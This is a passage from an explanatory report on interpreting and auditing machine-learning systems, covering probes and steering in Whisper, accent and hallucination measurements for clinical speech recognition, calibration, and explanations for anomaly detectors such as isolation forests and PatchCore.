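The same is true of information about the speaker. Probes on the encoder identified a speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% when Qwen2-Audio was asked directly. For four English accents, the paper reports 97.0% accuracy at layer 22, but that figure looks doubtful because the paper's appendix gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. An organisation should know that its recogniser holds such information, but would need other tests to find out whether the information affects the transcripts.

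### Flagging bad transcripts

Probes may be more useful for flagging bad transcripts, because a warning only needs to be accurate. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on the decoder's activations at the end of each transcript to distinguish Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones. The probe on the best layer was right 93.4% of the time on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6%.

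The sample sizes in the paper are inconsistent. It describes 150 perfect transcripts and the 200 worst, but gives the total as 400. Nearly all the accuracies in its layer-by-layer table fit a test set of 90, which would mean a total of 300 transcripts, since the researchers kept 30% for testing. With 90 test transcripts, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also makes its accuracy look higher.

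Many of the bad transcripts, which Glazer and colleagues call hallucinations, probably had a few wrong words and no invented sentences. Researchers use that term for fluent text with no connection to the recording. Whisper makes few mistakes on LibriSpeech's 2,620 clean recordings. Even if all of those mistakes fell in the 200 worst transcripts, and the recordings were equally long, the average error rate in those transcripts would be only about 28%.

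The tests also included no transcripts with moderate errors. "White rice" is a single plausible mistake in an otherwise perfect sentence, so the results don't show that the probe would detect it.

Another probe separated speech from other sounds. On 800 recordings, half of them speech, it made no mistakes at layers 10 to 28 of the decoder. The researchers concentrated on non-speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The network therefore contained the information needed to reject these recordings, even though it transcribed them.

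### How the transcript takes shape

The logit lens shows which token the decoder would choose if it stopped early. The decoder's last step multiplies its activations by a large table of weights to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step to the activations of earlier layers:

scores at layer l = E × activations at layer l

where E is the table of weights. In ordinary recordings in six languages, the token that Whisper eventually chose had a low probability until about layer 20 of 32, and then rose quickly.

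In our example, this method could show that "lice" led at layer 24 and "rice" overtook it at layer 28, which would tell a developer where to look. Glazer and colleagues didn't report the order in which candidates took the lead for the 153 errors, and that order wouldn't show why each candidate did so.

The researchers also skipped the encoder's last layers and passed activations from an earlier layer straight to the decoder. When the activations came from layers 20 to 27, Whisper sometimes began with the right words and then continued with fluent text that was not in the recording. One recording began "Yes, I need repose", and the transcript from layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Qwen2-Audio wrote "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, probably because it had memorised the phrase from a training dataset.

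These transcripts show what the decoder does with poor information from the encoder, which may resemble what it does with a bad recording. But the decoder was not trained on unfinished activations, so the experiment itself may cause some of the strange text.

### The attention head behind repeated text

Whisper sometimes repeats a word or phrase over and over. Glazer and colleagues describe a case in which a speaker says "hey" ten times and the transcript repeats it hundreds of times. Very noisy recordings and switching between languages can also cause this.

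The decoder uses cross-attention to take information from the encoder's representation of the recording, and self-attention to take it from the tokens already in the transcript. Each decoder layer has 20 cross-attention heads, which are small calculations that run in parallel and can draw on different parts of the recording.

The researchers collected 102 recordings that tend to cause repetition. They replaced activations with ones from a clean recording, or set them to zero. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and changing it in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Changing self-attention had no measurable effect. Changing only head 13 in layer 18, one of the model's 640 cross-attention heads, suppressed repetition by 78.1%.

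This is better evidence than the "white lice" result because Glazer and colleagues trace most of the effect to specific components, and other components don't produce it. They suggest that the decoder loses its connection to the sound and continues from its own text. In a typical case, cross-attention activity in layer 18 starts high and then falls, while self-attention activity stays high.

They also suggest that developers could change these components without harming ordinary transcripts, but they don't report error rates that would show this. It may not be so easy, judging by results from a similar method for invented text. According to Aparin and colleagues, Calm-Whisper identifies a few decoder heads that produce text from non-speech recordings. Switching these heads off cut the share of such recordings that produced text from 96% to 24%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from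 2.1% to 3.6%. Retraining them worked better, cutting the share to 16% and raising the error rate only to 2.2%.

### Breaking activations into features

A single activation can respond to several unrelated things, such as laughter and a particular vowel, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. If laughter corresponds to the pattern (1, 1) and the vowel to (0, 1), it would rewrite the activations (2, 5) as

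(2, 5) = 2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1)

The patterns are learned rather than specified in advance. Training adjusts them to reproduce the original activations as closely as possible, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers then listen to the recordings that activate a feature most and try to name it.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the encoder of a small version of Whisper and on HuBERT, another speech model. They rewrote each layer's 768 activations as 6,144 features, about 50 of which were active at a time. They found features for sounds such as laughter, sighs and sneezes.

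If the features describe the model, retraining the autoencoder from different random weights should produce mostly the same features. According to the paper, over 50% of features are stable in this sense. Two features count as the same if both are active in more than half of the moments when at least one is. The table below shows the results for HuBERT on LibriSpeech.

| HuBERT layer | Features found again, out of 6,144 | Share |
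|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

The claim therefore holds for only two of the five layers. The tables include no such comparison for Whisper, only a much easier one between its features and those from an earlier stage of the same training run. A developer who finds a "laughter" feature in Whisper can't assume that another autoencoder would find it too.

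The features don't correspond neatly to speech sounds either. The researchers may need to remove hundreds of features to make the activations of the small Whisper or HuBERT useless for recognising a spoken letter. In their example, erasing the letter "A" took 1,152 features. They also report that features identify the current phoneme with 92% accuracy in Whisper, but they count a moment as correct if any active feature has the right label. Dozens of features are active at once, so this measure has the same weakness as counting any successful patch.

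### Steering Whisper away from invented text

Researchers can also test features by changing them, a method called steering. They raise or lower selected features, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network on them. In *AudioSAE*, steering 100 features reduced the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper misclassified as speech from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering three times as strongly almost eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

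In their later paper, Aparin and colleagues explain why Whisper invents text. Its training recordings came from the internet, and nobody checked them all by hand. Some contained silence, noise or music paired with unrelated text, so the network learned to produce words for sounds that contain none.

Whisper has a filter that should remove these transcripts. It discards a segment if the probability of "no speech" is high and the average probability of the tokens is low. But Whisper often assigns high probabilities to invented text, which then passes the filter.

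The researchers steered the large version of Whisper by changing only ten features in a layer. They chose the features with a classifier that predicts which non-speech recordings will pass the filter.

| | No steering | Last encoder layer | Two encoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech recordings that pass the filter | 86.9% | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Word error rate, clean English | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
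| Word error rate, harder English | 4.0% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Character error rate, Chinese | 9.3% | 42.9% | 59.9% |

Steering the last layer gives most of the benefit with a fairly small increase in English errors. Steering a second layer as well adds very little benefit and nearly doubles the original error rate. For Chinese, either version would make the recogniser almost useless. Aparin and colleagues attribute part of this to the autoencoder, which wasn't trained on Chinese speech. Inserting it without changing any features doubled the Chinese error rate to 19.1%, averaged across layers.

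The experiment shows that these features affect whether Whisper writes text for non-speech, but not what they represent, because the classifier selected them for their usefulness and nobody had to name them. A developer can use them to reduce invented text without being able to say why a particular invented sentence appeared.

### What to tell the speaker

The speaker who said "lice" can find out from an older recogniser that the sound matched "lice" better, but that it wrote "rice" because that word was much more common after "white". The speaker can understand this explanation without knowing how the acoustic model works, and an editor can use it to correct the transcript.

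An organisation using Whisper could show that "lice" was the second choice and give both probabilities. It could also report what happened when it silenced "dinner" or recorded the phrase in another sentence. These experiments don't require access to individual activations, and they answer the speaker's question more directly than a description of head 13 or a feature in layer 32.

The organisation could run both sentences through a separate language model and find that "rice" is more probable. This would recreate one column of the older recogniser's table, but Whisper didn't use that number, so it would give only a guess at why Whisper wrote the word until an experiment showed that changing the context changes the word.

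## Fairness, safety and other records for a speech recogniser

Suppose a clinic buys dictation software that records consultations and transcribes them for the patient's file. Patients may ask how accurately the software transcribes people who speak as they do, how often it adds words nobody said, and who corrects its errors. The clinic can answer these questions if it has made the right measurements and kept the right records, even though nobody there can explain why the network wrote "isn't" when the patient said "is".

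### How an average hides a group

The vendor will probably quote one overall word error rate, an average that mostly reflects the largest group of speakers. Suppose 95% of the words at the clinic come from people with the local accent and 5% from people with another accent, and the vendor releases an update.

| | Local accent | Other accent | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5.0% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
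| After the update | 3.5% | 40.0% | 5.3% |

The overall rate before the update is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

and it falls to 5.3% afterwards. The vendor could honestly call the new version more accurate, although the error rate for the smaller group has risen to 40%.

### Black and white speakers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) found a large racial gap in the accuracy of software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They compared 2,141 snippets from interviews with 73 Black Americans with the same number from interviews with 42 white Americans, matching the two sets by speakers' age and gender and by snippet length.

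| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate, five systems | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft, the most accurate | 27% | 15% |
| Apple, the least accurate | 45% | 23% |
| Snippets with an average error rate above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Identical short phrases, Microsoft | 13% | 7% |
| Identical short phrases, Apple | 28% | 12% |

The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. Missing vocabulary couldn't explain it, because the systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that either group used. The companies' language models weren't available, so the researchers tested three public ones. All three predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better, even though they gave a much higher probability to "he's a pastor" than to "he a pastor", a common form in African American English.

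Finally, they compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words. The gap remained, so they concluded that it came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the companies had trained them on too little audio from Black speakers.

The phrase test shows that the gap comes from something in the sound, which could include the recording as well as the voice. In one of the three places with Black speakers, the interviews were recorded on cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues think this had little effect, and the results from Washington support that view. The recordings there had a median error rate of 31% even though they were digital, compared with 15–18% in the two places with white speakers. In Rochester, where the Black speakers used the fewest features of the dialect, the median was only 20%.

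An end-to-end recogniser has no separate acoustic model to which errors can be traced, but the clinic can still use the phrase test by asking people with different accents to read the same sentences and comparing the transcripts. The comparison would also suit the fairness explanation, for which the ICO suggests showing whether a similar person of another ethnicity would have had the same result.

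### Accents and speech impairments since then

The companies have replaced the software behind the 2020 figures, but large gaps remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (southern English and Irish speakers) to 26 points (American speakers and people with a Vietnamese accent).

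The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the set with the Irish speakers, the gap grew again with the latest releases and was back at about 9 points for the newest system.

Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look larger than those a typical speaker would experience. The 16 systems also come from different developers with different aims. The largest deterioration, between a version of Whisper and Meta's later MMS, was 65 points for people whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, not to replace Whisper, but a clinic that changes vendors could have the same problem.

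A low average error rate doesn't rule this out. Nvidia's Canary led a public ranking with an error rate of about 5%, but did worse than earlier versions of Whisper on two accents, by 6.7 and 10.1 points. The clinic also can't assume that the developer has checked. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' reports considered accent at all.

Recent figures for speech impairments are harder to find. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell substantially for people who stutter or have slurred speech, but gives no rates. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites a finding by Amann and colleagues that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words, such as "um". The 2020 comparison left such fillers out of its error rates. This is reasonable for most uses, but a speech therapist may need to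 know where a patient hesitated.

The clinic therefore has to measure error rates for its own patients and report how many people each rate is based on, because in a group of only three speakers, one person who mumbles can double the rate.

### Text that nobody spoke

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper adds text that nobody spoke. They used AphasiaBank interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them all through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

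Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. They found invented text in at least one run for 187 segments (1.4%), and in 312 of the 26,280 transcripts overall (1.2%). The method misses anything Whisper invented in the same words both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

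The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Some described violence, and others contained made-up names, family relationships or illnesses. One speaker mentioned a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. A doctor reading a transcript would notice an addition like that, but might miss an invented symptom.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their audio contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that Whisper turns the background noise in these pauses into words.

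The link with pauses is fairly weak. Among people with aphasia, the segments with invented text were 42.4% non-speech on average, and the rest were 40.6%. In the researchers' statistical model, raising the non-speech share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by

exp(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28

if everything else stays the same. Cutting out silences should therefore help, but it probably wouldn't solve the problem.

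In December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. The researchers found no invented text when they ran the same segments through services from five other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked these segments because Whisper failed on them, so they could easily have missed recordings on which the other services fail.

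Newer tests use recordings with no speech at all, for which any text is an invention. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, found that four other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files. (One of them, Qwen2-Audio, contains Whisper's encoder.)

Barański and colleagues tested Whisper on non-speech audio in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Whisper's large version wrote text for 40.3% of the recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin and colleagues measured more than twice that rate on other recordings before they steered the network.

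These rates are much higher than 1.4% because that figure comes from recordings of people talking. The rates also vary so much between collections that the clinic should test the recogniser in its own rooms, with the printer running and nobody speaking.

### Which mistakes matter

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to rate 298 differences between what patients said and what a recogniser wrote. The clinicians judged whether each difference would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their ratings poorly. The paper gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". This single wrong word would add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate in a 1,000-word consultation.

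Ellis and colleagues also adapted a language model to do the rating, and it matched the clinicians' agreed answer 90% of the time. But the test had only 50 examples, and several of the researchers work for the company that supplied some of the calls.

In another paper called *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested clinical scribes, which combine a recogniser with a language model that writes the notes. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe outputs. The clinic's safety record should therefore count invented text and mistakes in negations, drug names and doses separately.

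### Confidence scores and calibration

Software can convert a recogniser's probabilities into a confidence score for each word. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the words are right, so that 90% of the words with a score of 0.9 are correct. To find out, someone has to compare a sample of transcripts with the audio. For 1,000 words, the result might look like this:

| Confidence | Words | Average score | Correct words | Share correct |
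|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 0.98 | 768 | 96% |
| Medium | 150 | 0.80 | 105 | 70% |
| Low | 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 40% |

The scores are too high in every row. The average gap, weighted by the number of words, is

(800 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.036

The clinic could correct this by, for example, showing 0.70 whenever the software gives 0.80. The transcript would stay the same, but the doctor would know better how far to trust each word.

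If the software highlights every word in the medium and low rows, the doctor has 200 words to check, and 75 of them are wrong. Precision, the share of highlighted words that are wrong, is 37.5%. Recall, the share of all 107 mistakes that the software highlights, is 70%. The ICO's example of choosing a measure, "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives", is backwards, because raising precision can increase false negatives. Highlighting only the low row would raise precision to 60% but leave 77 mistakes unhighlighted instead of 32.

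Overall calibration can hide poor results for one group, just as an average error rate can. Suppose a recogniser gives 700 words a score of 0.9. Speakers with the local accent said 600 of them, and the recogniser got 570 right. Speakers with another accent said the other 100, and it got 60 right. The total is 630 out of 700, or exactly 90%, so the scores look perfectly calibrated, but only 60% of the second group's words are right.

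The recogniser also gives no confidence score to a word it leaves out, so the doctor gets no warning about a missing "not". Whisper often gives invented text a high probability, so the doctor can't assume that an unhighlighted sentence is correct.

### Keeping the audio

Time stamps record where each word starts and ends in the audio. With them, the doctor can click on "isn't" and hear what the patient said. If Whisper invented a sentence, the doctor will hear a pause or background noise instead. The time stamps are estimates, so the software should also play a few seconds on either side of the word. A long stretch of speech with no words attached suggests the recogniser missed something.

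The clinic has to save the original transcript, the doctor's corrections and the software's version number at the time of the consultation, because running the audio again may produce different text. This happened in *Careless Whisper* even with the setting that should minimise randomness. The clinic could also run each recording twice and highlight the differences, which is how the researchers found their 187 segments.

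Keeping audio is risky because patients talk about their families, money and mental health, and a voice can identify its owner. Elsayed recommends keeping as little raw audio as feasible. The clinic could delete each recording after the doctor has checked the transcript and the patient has had a fixed period to dispute it. Nobody could then use the recording to settle a disagreement about what the patient said.

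A recording is also no use if nobody listens to it. Elsayed warns that doctors under time pressure check less carefully when a note looks good enough, and recommends that before signing they at least review the medication, problem list, treatment plan and important negatives, such as "no chest pain".

### Data, versions and a responsible person

In its checklist, the ICO asks organisations to make clear which data they used for training, for testing and as a holdout. Developers use test data to compare versions while they are still making changes, so they tend to pick a version that happens to suit it. They use the holdout data only at the end, which makes it the fairest guide to how the model will do on new recordings. For speech, they also need to keep each speaker in only one of the three sets, or the model may do well on the holdout because it has learned the voices.

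A clinic that buys its software can make its own holdout. It can ask patients with a range of accents and impairments for permission to record them, pay people to transcribe the recordings, and never give the recordings or transcripts to the vendor. But if it uses the recordings to choose between ten vendors, they become test data, and the clinic needs new ones to estimate the error rate of the software it chose.

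The ICO also wants a record of every update, what changed and how this affects the model's outputs. Whisper's improvement during 2023 shows why, since an error rate from May was a poor guide to the software used with patients in December. Metzger and colleagues' results show that newer software can also be worse for some speakers. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may be able to change it without warning, so the contract should require notice and enough time to repeat the tests.

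Someone at the clinic must also be responsible for validating explainability. That person could check each month that the time stamps lead to the right audio, that the calibration table is still accurate, and that staff can explain a highlighted word to a patient. Patients also need a contact for reviews, and the ICO accepts a role or team instead of a named individual. Elsayed notes that doctors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their notes while vendors control the design and updates, and recommends writing down who does what.

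### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that gives a trained model's version, intended uses, test data, results for different groups and known weaknesses. A datasheet is a similar document for a collection of data. For a speech recogniser, it would include who collected the recordings and why, where the speakers came from, whether they consented, who wrote the transcripts and what the collection leaves out.

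A model card might report only average error rates, and a datasheet might list 50,000 hours of "English" without mentioning accents, so the clinic should check both against its own tests.

Many vendors treat their training data as a trade secret. The clinic can still ask for a general description of the sources, the test results by accent, the dates of updates, and a written statement on whether the vendor will train on its patients' recordings. It can also negotiate the right to audit the vendor. The ICO expects organisations to explain how they vetted data from third parties. Without a datasheet, the clinic would have to say that it couldn't vet the training data and tested the finished software instead. Its tests may show that the software works badly for Irish patients, but not whether a lack of Irish speakers in the training data is the cause.

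### What the clinic can tell a patient

The impact explanation should come before the recording starts, while the patient can still refuse. According to Elsayed, clinics often say only that recording "assists documentation". A better explanation would include the risk that mistakes spread from one note to later ones, and the offer of a human note-taker for anyone whose speech the software recognises poorly. Recognition errors can have emotional as well as medical effects. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that these errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

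| Type | The patient's question | What the clinic needs | When to make it | What nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did it write "isn't"? | Audio, time stamps, the runner-up words and their scores | During the consultation | How the network combined sound and context |
| Responsibility | Who checks this, and who can correct it? | A list of roles, a contact for reviews and a log of corrections | Before first use, then after each correction or change of staff | Which of the vendor's design choices led to the mistake |
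| Data | What did it learn from, and what happens to my recording? | The vendor's datasheet and the clinic's rules on keeping audio | Before purchase | Whether undisclosed training data included voices like the patient's |
| Fairness | Does it work as well for people who speak like me? | Error rates by group and tests with identical sentences | Before first use and before each update | Whether the patient's accent caused this particular mistake |
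| Safety and performance | How often is it wrong? | Rates of serious errors and invented text, a calibration table and a version history | Before first use and before each update | Whether a transcript that nobody has checked is right |
| Impact | What could a mistake do to my care? | An assessment of likely harms and a log of incidents | Before first use, then after each incident | The harm from mistakes that nobody noticed |

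A patient whose file wrongly says there was no bleeding could object that most of this justifies the clinic's procedures, not the sentence in the file. The error rates, model card and list of roles would be the same if the transcript had been correct. The ICO says the main aim of an explanation is to justify a particular result to the person affected, and it asks for the reasoning as well as evidence of good practice.

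A patient whose words were transcribed wrongly mainly needs the file corrected, and the recording is more useful for that than an explanation of the error, because anyone can listen to it and hear whether the patient said "is" or "isn't". A loan applicant has no such record of the right answer and so depends much more on the lender's reasons.

This reply works only while the clinic still has the audio, and only for mistakes that someone notices. It doesn't help the developer prevent the error from happening again, because that requires knowing the cause, and it doesn't provide the rationale that the ICO asks for. The clinic should tell patients that it can show them what the software got wrong but not why.

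## Anomaly scores for transactions and factory images

Suppose a bank's fraud software gives a customer's £200 card payment a high anomaly score, which measures how much an input differs from normal data. The bank blocks the payment as a result, and the customer asks why. The ICO describes a similar case, in which fraud software places someone "at a certain distance away from other people" based on past transactions, and says this may need explaining.

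The bird and eye classifiers learned from labelled examples of every category. An anomaly detector learns mainly from normal cases, because frauds and factory defects are rare and new ones may not resemble earlier ones. An explanation can therefore show what is unusual about a payment but not why it looks like fraud, and the payment may be legitimate, such as a customer buying a sofa.

The lack of labels also makes detectors hard to check. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, say that without labelled cases nobody can test a detector adequately, so users either trust it blindly or don't use it.

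### Distance from normal payments

The simplest anomaly score measures how far the payment is from the customer's average payment. To compare differences in pounds with differences in hours, the bank divides each difference by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. If the customer's payments average £60 with a standard deviation of £35, a £200 payment is (200 − 60) / 35 = 4 standard deviations above the average.

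| Feature | Standard deviations from average | Squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 | 16 | 16/17, or 94% |
| Time of day | 1 | 1 | 1/17, or 6% |
| Country | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The squared distance is 4² + 1² + 0² = 17. Each feature adds its own term, so the bank can tell the customer that the transaction amount accounts for 94% of the score. This explanation is completely faithful because it uses the same terms that produce the score.

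The anomaly score can be divided cleanly between features only if the distance treats them separately. If the customer usually spends more in the evening, £200 at 8 pm is less strange than £200 at 8 am. A more complex distance can account for this, but it includes terms that multiply amount by time, which can't be assigned to either feature alone.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest, a widely used detector for tables of data, measures how easily random splits can separate a case from the others:

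1. The software picks a random sample of, say, 256 payments.
2. It chooses a feature and a cut-off at random, such as "amount above £130", and splits the payments into two groups.
3. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every payment is alone or has gone through eight splits.
4. It repeats this with new samples until it has perhaps 100 trees.

An unusual payment tends to end up alone after only a few splits. If E[h] is the average number of splits for a payment and n is the sample size, then

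score = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

where c(n) is the average number of splits to expect in a tree of n cases:

c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

For n = 256, c is about 10.2. The average number of splits can exceed eight because the standard method adds an estimate of the remaining splits for payments that are still together when a tree stops. A payment with an average of 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one with an average of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.2), or about 0.71.

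The formula has no separate term for the amount or the time of day. One tree may isolate the £200 payment with its first split, on amount. Another may split on time, country and time again before it reaches amount, and those first three splits may do almost nothing to separate the payment. A person can read either tree, but the score is an average over 100 trees, each with its own path. Carletti and colleagues point out that the features in an ordinary random forest are at least chosen for their usefulness, whereas here they are chosen at random.

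Their method, DIFFI, looks for features that appear on short paths. In the version for single cases, every feature on a path of length h gets a credit of 1/h − 1/8, where 8 is the maximum length. DIFFI then averages each feature's credits over its appearances, so that a feature doesn't gain from being picked more often. In the two trees above, the paths have lengths 1 and 4:

| Feature | Credit in the first tree | Credits in the second tree | Average |
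|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Time of day | – | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Country | – | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The amount comes out on top. These averages only rank the features. Unlike the 16/17 or Shapley values, they aren't shares of the score.

### Tests against known causes

Carletti and colleagues checked such rankings on anomalies whose causes they knew. They generated 1,000 training cases with six features, four of which were noise, then tested the forest on 300 new anomalies that were unusual in the first feature, the second or both. DIFFI and SHAP both identified the right features for the anomalies that the forest detected. DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per case, and SHAP took 0.221 seconds.

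The second test used 213 samples of glass, described by their refractive index and the concentrations of eight elements. Window glass counted as normal, and the forest flagged 28 of 29 samples of headlamp glass as anomalies. Headlamps contain aluminium as a reflective coating and barium for heat resistance, so the researchers expected those two elements to matter most. DIFFI ranked them first and second for most samples, while SHAP usually put barium first and magnesium second.

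Carletti and colleagues treat this as evidence for DIFFI, but the test compares the rankings with facts about glass, not with what the forest computed. If the headlamp samples also had unusual magnesium levels, the forest may well have isolated them by magnesium, and SHAP would then be more faithful than DIFFI. The researchers could have checked by replacing the magnesium values with typical ones and measuring how far the anomaly scores fell.

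### Maps of defects in factory images

Photographs of factory products allow a more direct check, because an inspector can outline the defect. MVTec AD, the best-known collection for this purpose, has 5,354 images of ten kinds of object and five textures, such as bottles, screws and carpet. According to *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of explainable anomaly detection, the collection covers 73 types of defect and marks the exact pixels of each defect. The training images show only undamaged products.

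Several detectors produce a map of the defect in the course of calculating the score, so they need no separate explanation method. One kind uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and redraws it from them. If the autoencoder has only ever practised on undamaged bottles, it should redraw a cracked bottle without the crack. The score is the reconstruction error:

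score = sum over all pixels of (original − redrawn)²

If a pixel in the crack has a brightness of 0.2 and the redrawn one has 0.8, that pixel adds 0.36 to the anomaly score. The map shows each pixel's term, just as the bank's table showed the 16 and the 1. An autoencoder that copies too well will redraw the crack, so the map won't show it. If the autoencoder draws fine texture badly, the map will mark healthy wood grain as damage.

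PatchCore compares parts of the image with stored examples instead. *IM-IAD* (2023), a comparison of industrial detectors, describes the procedure:

1. A network already trained on ordinary photographs turns each patch of every normal image into a list of activations.
2. The software thins out this collection by repeatedly keeping the patch that differs most from those it has already kept.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored one.
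4. The largest of these distances is the score of the whole image.

If four patches are at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 3.1 and 0.7 from their nearest normal matches, the image's score is the largest distance, 3.1, which comes from the third patch. An inspector can view that patch beside its nearest normal match. ProtoPNet explains a classification by pointing to stored patches that the image resembles, whereas here the explanation for the alarm is that the patch resembles none of the stored ones. Both methods share the weakness that the network's distances may not match human judgments of similarity, so two patches that are far apart in its feature space may look alike to the inspector.

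In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network whose output is itself a map of the anomalies in an image. Training keeps the values in the output grid small for normal images, so large values mark anomalous regions. Adding only about five defects with hand-drawn outlines to the training data improved the results significantly.

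These maps show where the image is unusual but not what the fault is, so an inspector still has to decide whether a bright spot is a crack or a piece of dust.

### How well the detectors find defects

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defective images caught against the share of normal images wrongly flagged as the cut-off score changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. If two defective images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the defective image scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 83%. Researchers also calculate AUROC for individual pixels to test whether the map marks defects in the right place.

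Detectors have little room left to improve on MVTec AD. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), the paper that introduced PatchCore, reported an image-level AUROC of 99.1% and a pixel-level AUROC of 98.1%. According to *NFAD* (2026), which presents a newer detector, every competitive method now has an image-level AUROC between 98.4% and 99.7%.

An anomaly map can have a high pixel AUROC even if most of the pixels it marks are normal. Suppose 1,000 pixels out of a million are defective, and each of them scores higher than 98% of the normal pixels but lower than the other 2%. The AUROC is 98%. But a cut-off low enough to mark the whole defect also marks about 20,000 normal pixels, so less than 5% of the marked pixels are defective.

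The F1 score is stricter. It combines precision and recall, calculated here for marked pixels instead of highlighted words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the software marks the whole defect, so recall is 100%, but precision is 4.8% because most of the marked area is undamaged. F1 is 9%.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a harder collection of more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. The exact defect outlines for part of the test set are secret, so developers have to submit their maps to a server for scoring. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports the following pixel-level F1 scores.

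| Detector | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, the best entry in the previous year's challenge | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

SuperADD works like PatchCore but uses a newer network and cleans up its maps afterwards. ISVL is largely based on reconstruction, so neither approach is far ahead of the other. F1 depends on the cut-off as well as the scores, which may explain part of PatchCore's collapse.

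The averages also combine widely different scores for individual products. With the training lighting, SuperADD scored 88.5% on fabric but 11.6% on cans, where many scratches are very thin. It also had trouble with missing parts, such as an empty vial or a wall plug with a piece broken off. This is probably because every patch of an empty vial can look normal on its own, much as BagNet could classify a picture of loose wheels as a bicycle.

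Anomalies are even harder to detect when products vary from one item to the next. *Kaputt* (Hofer, 2025) took methods that excel on MVTec AD and tested them on images of varied items in varied poses, with few undamaged examples of each item. None scored above 57% AUROC, only slightly better than guessing.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

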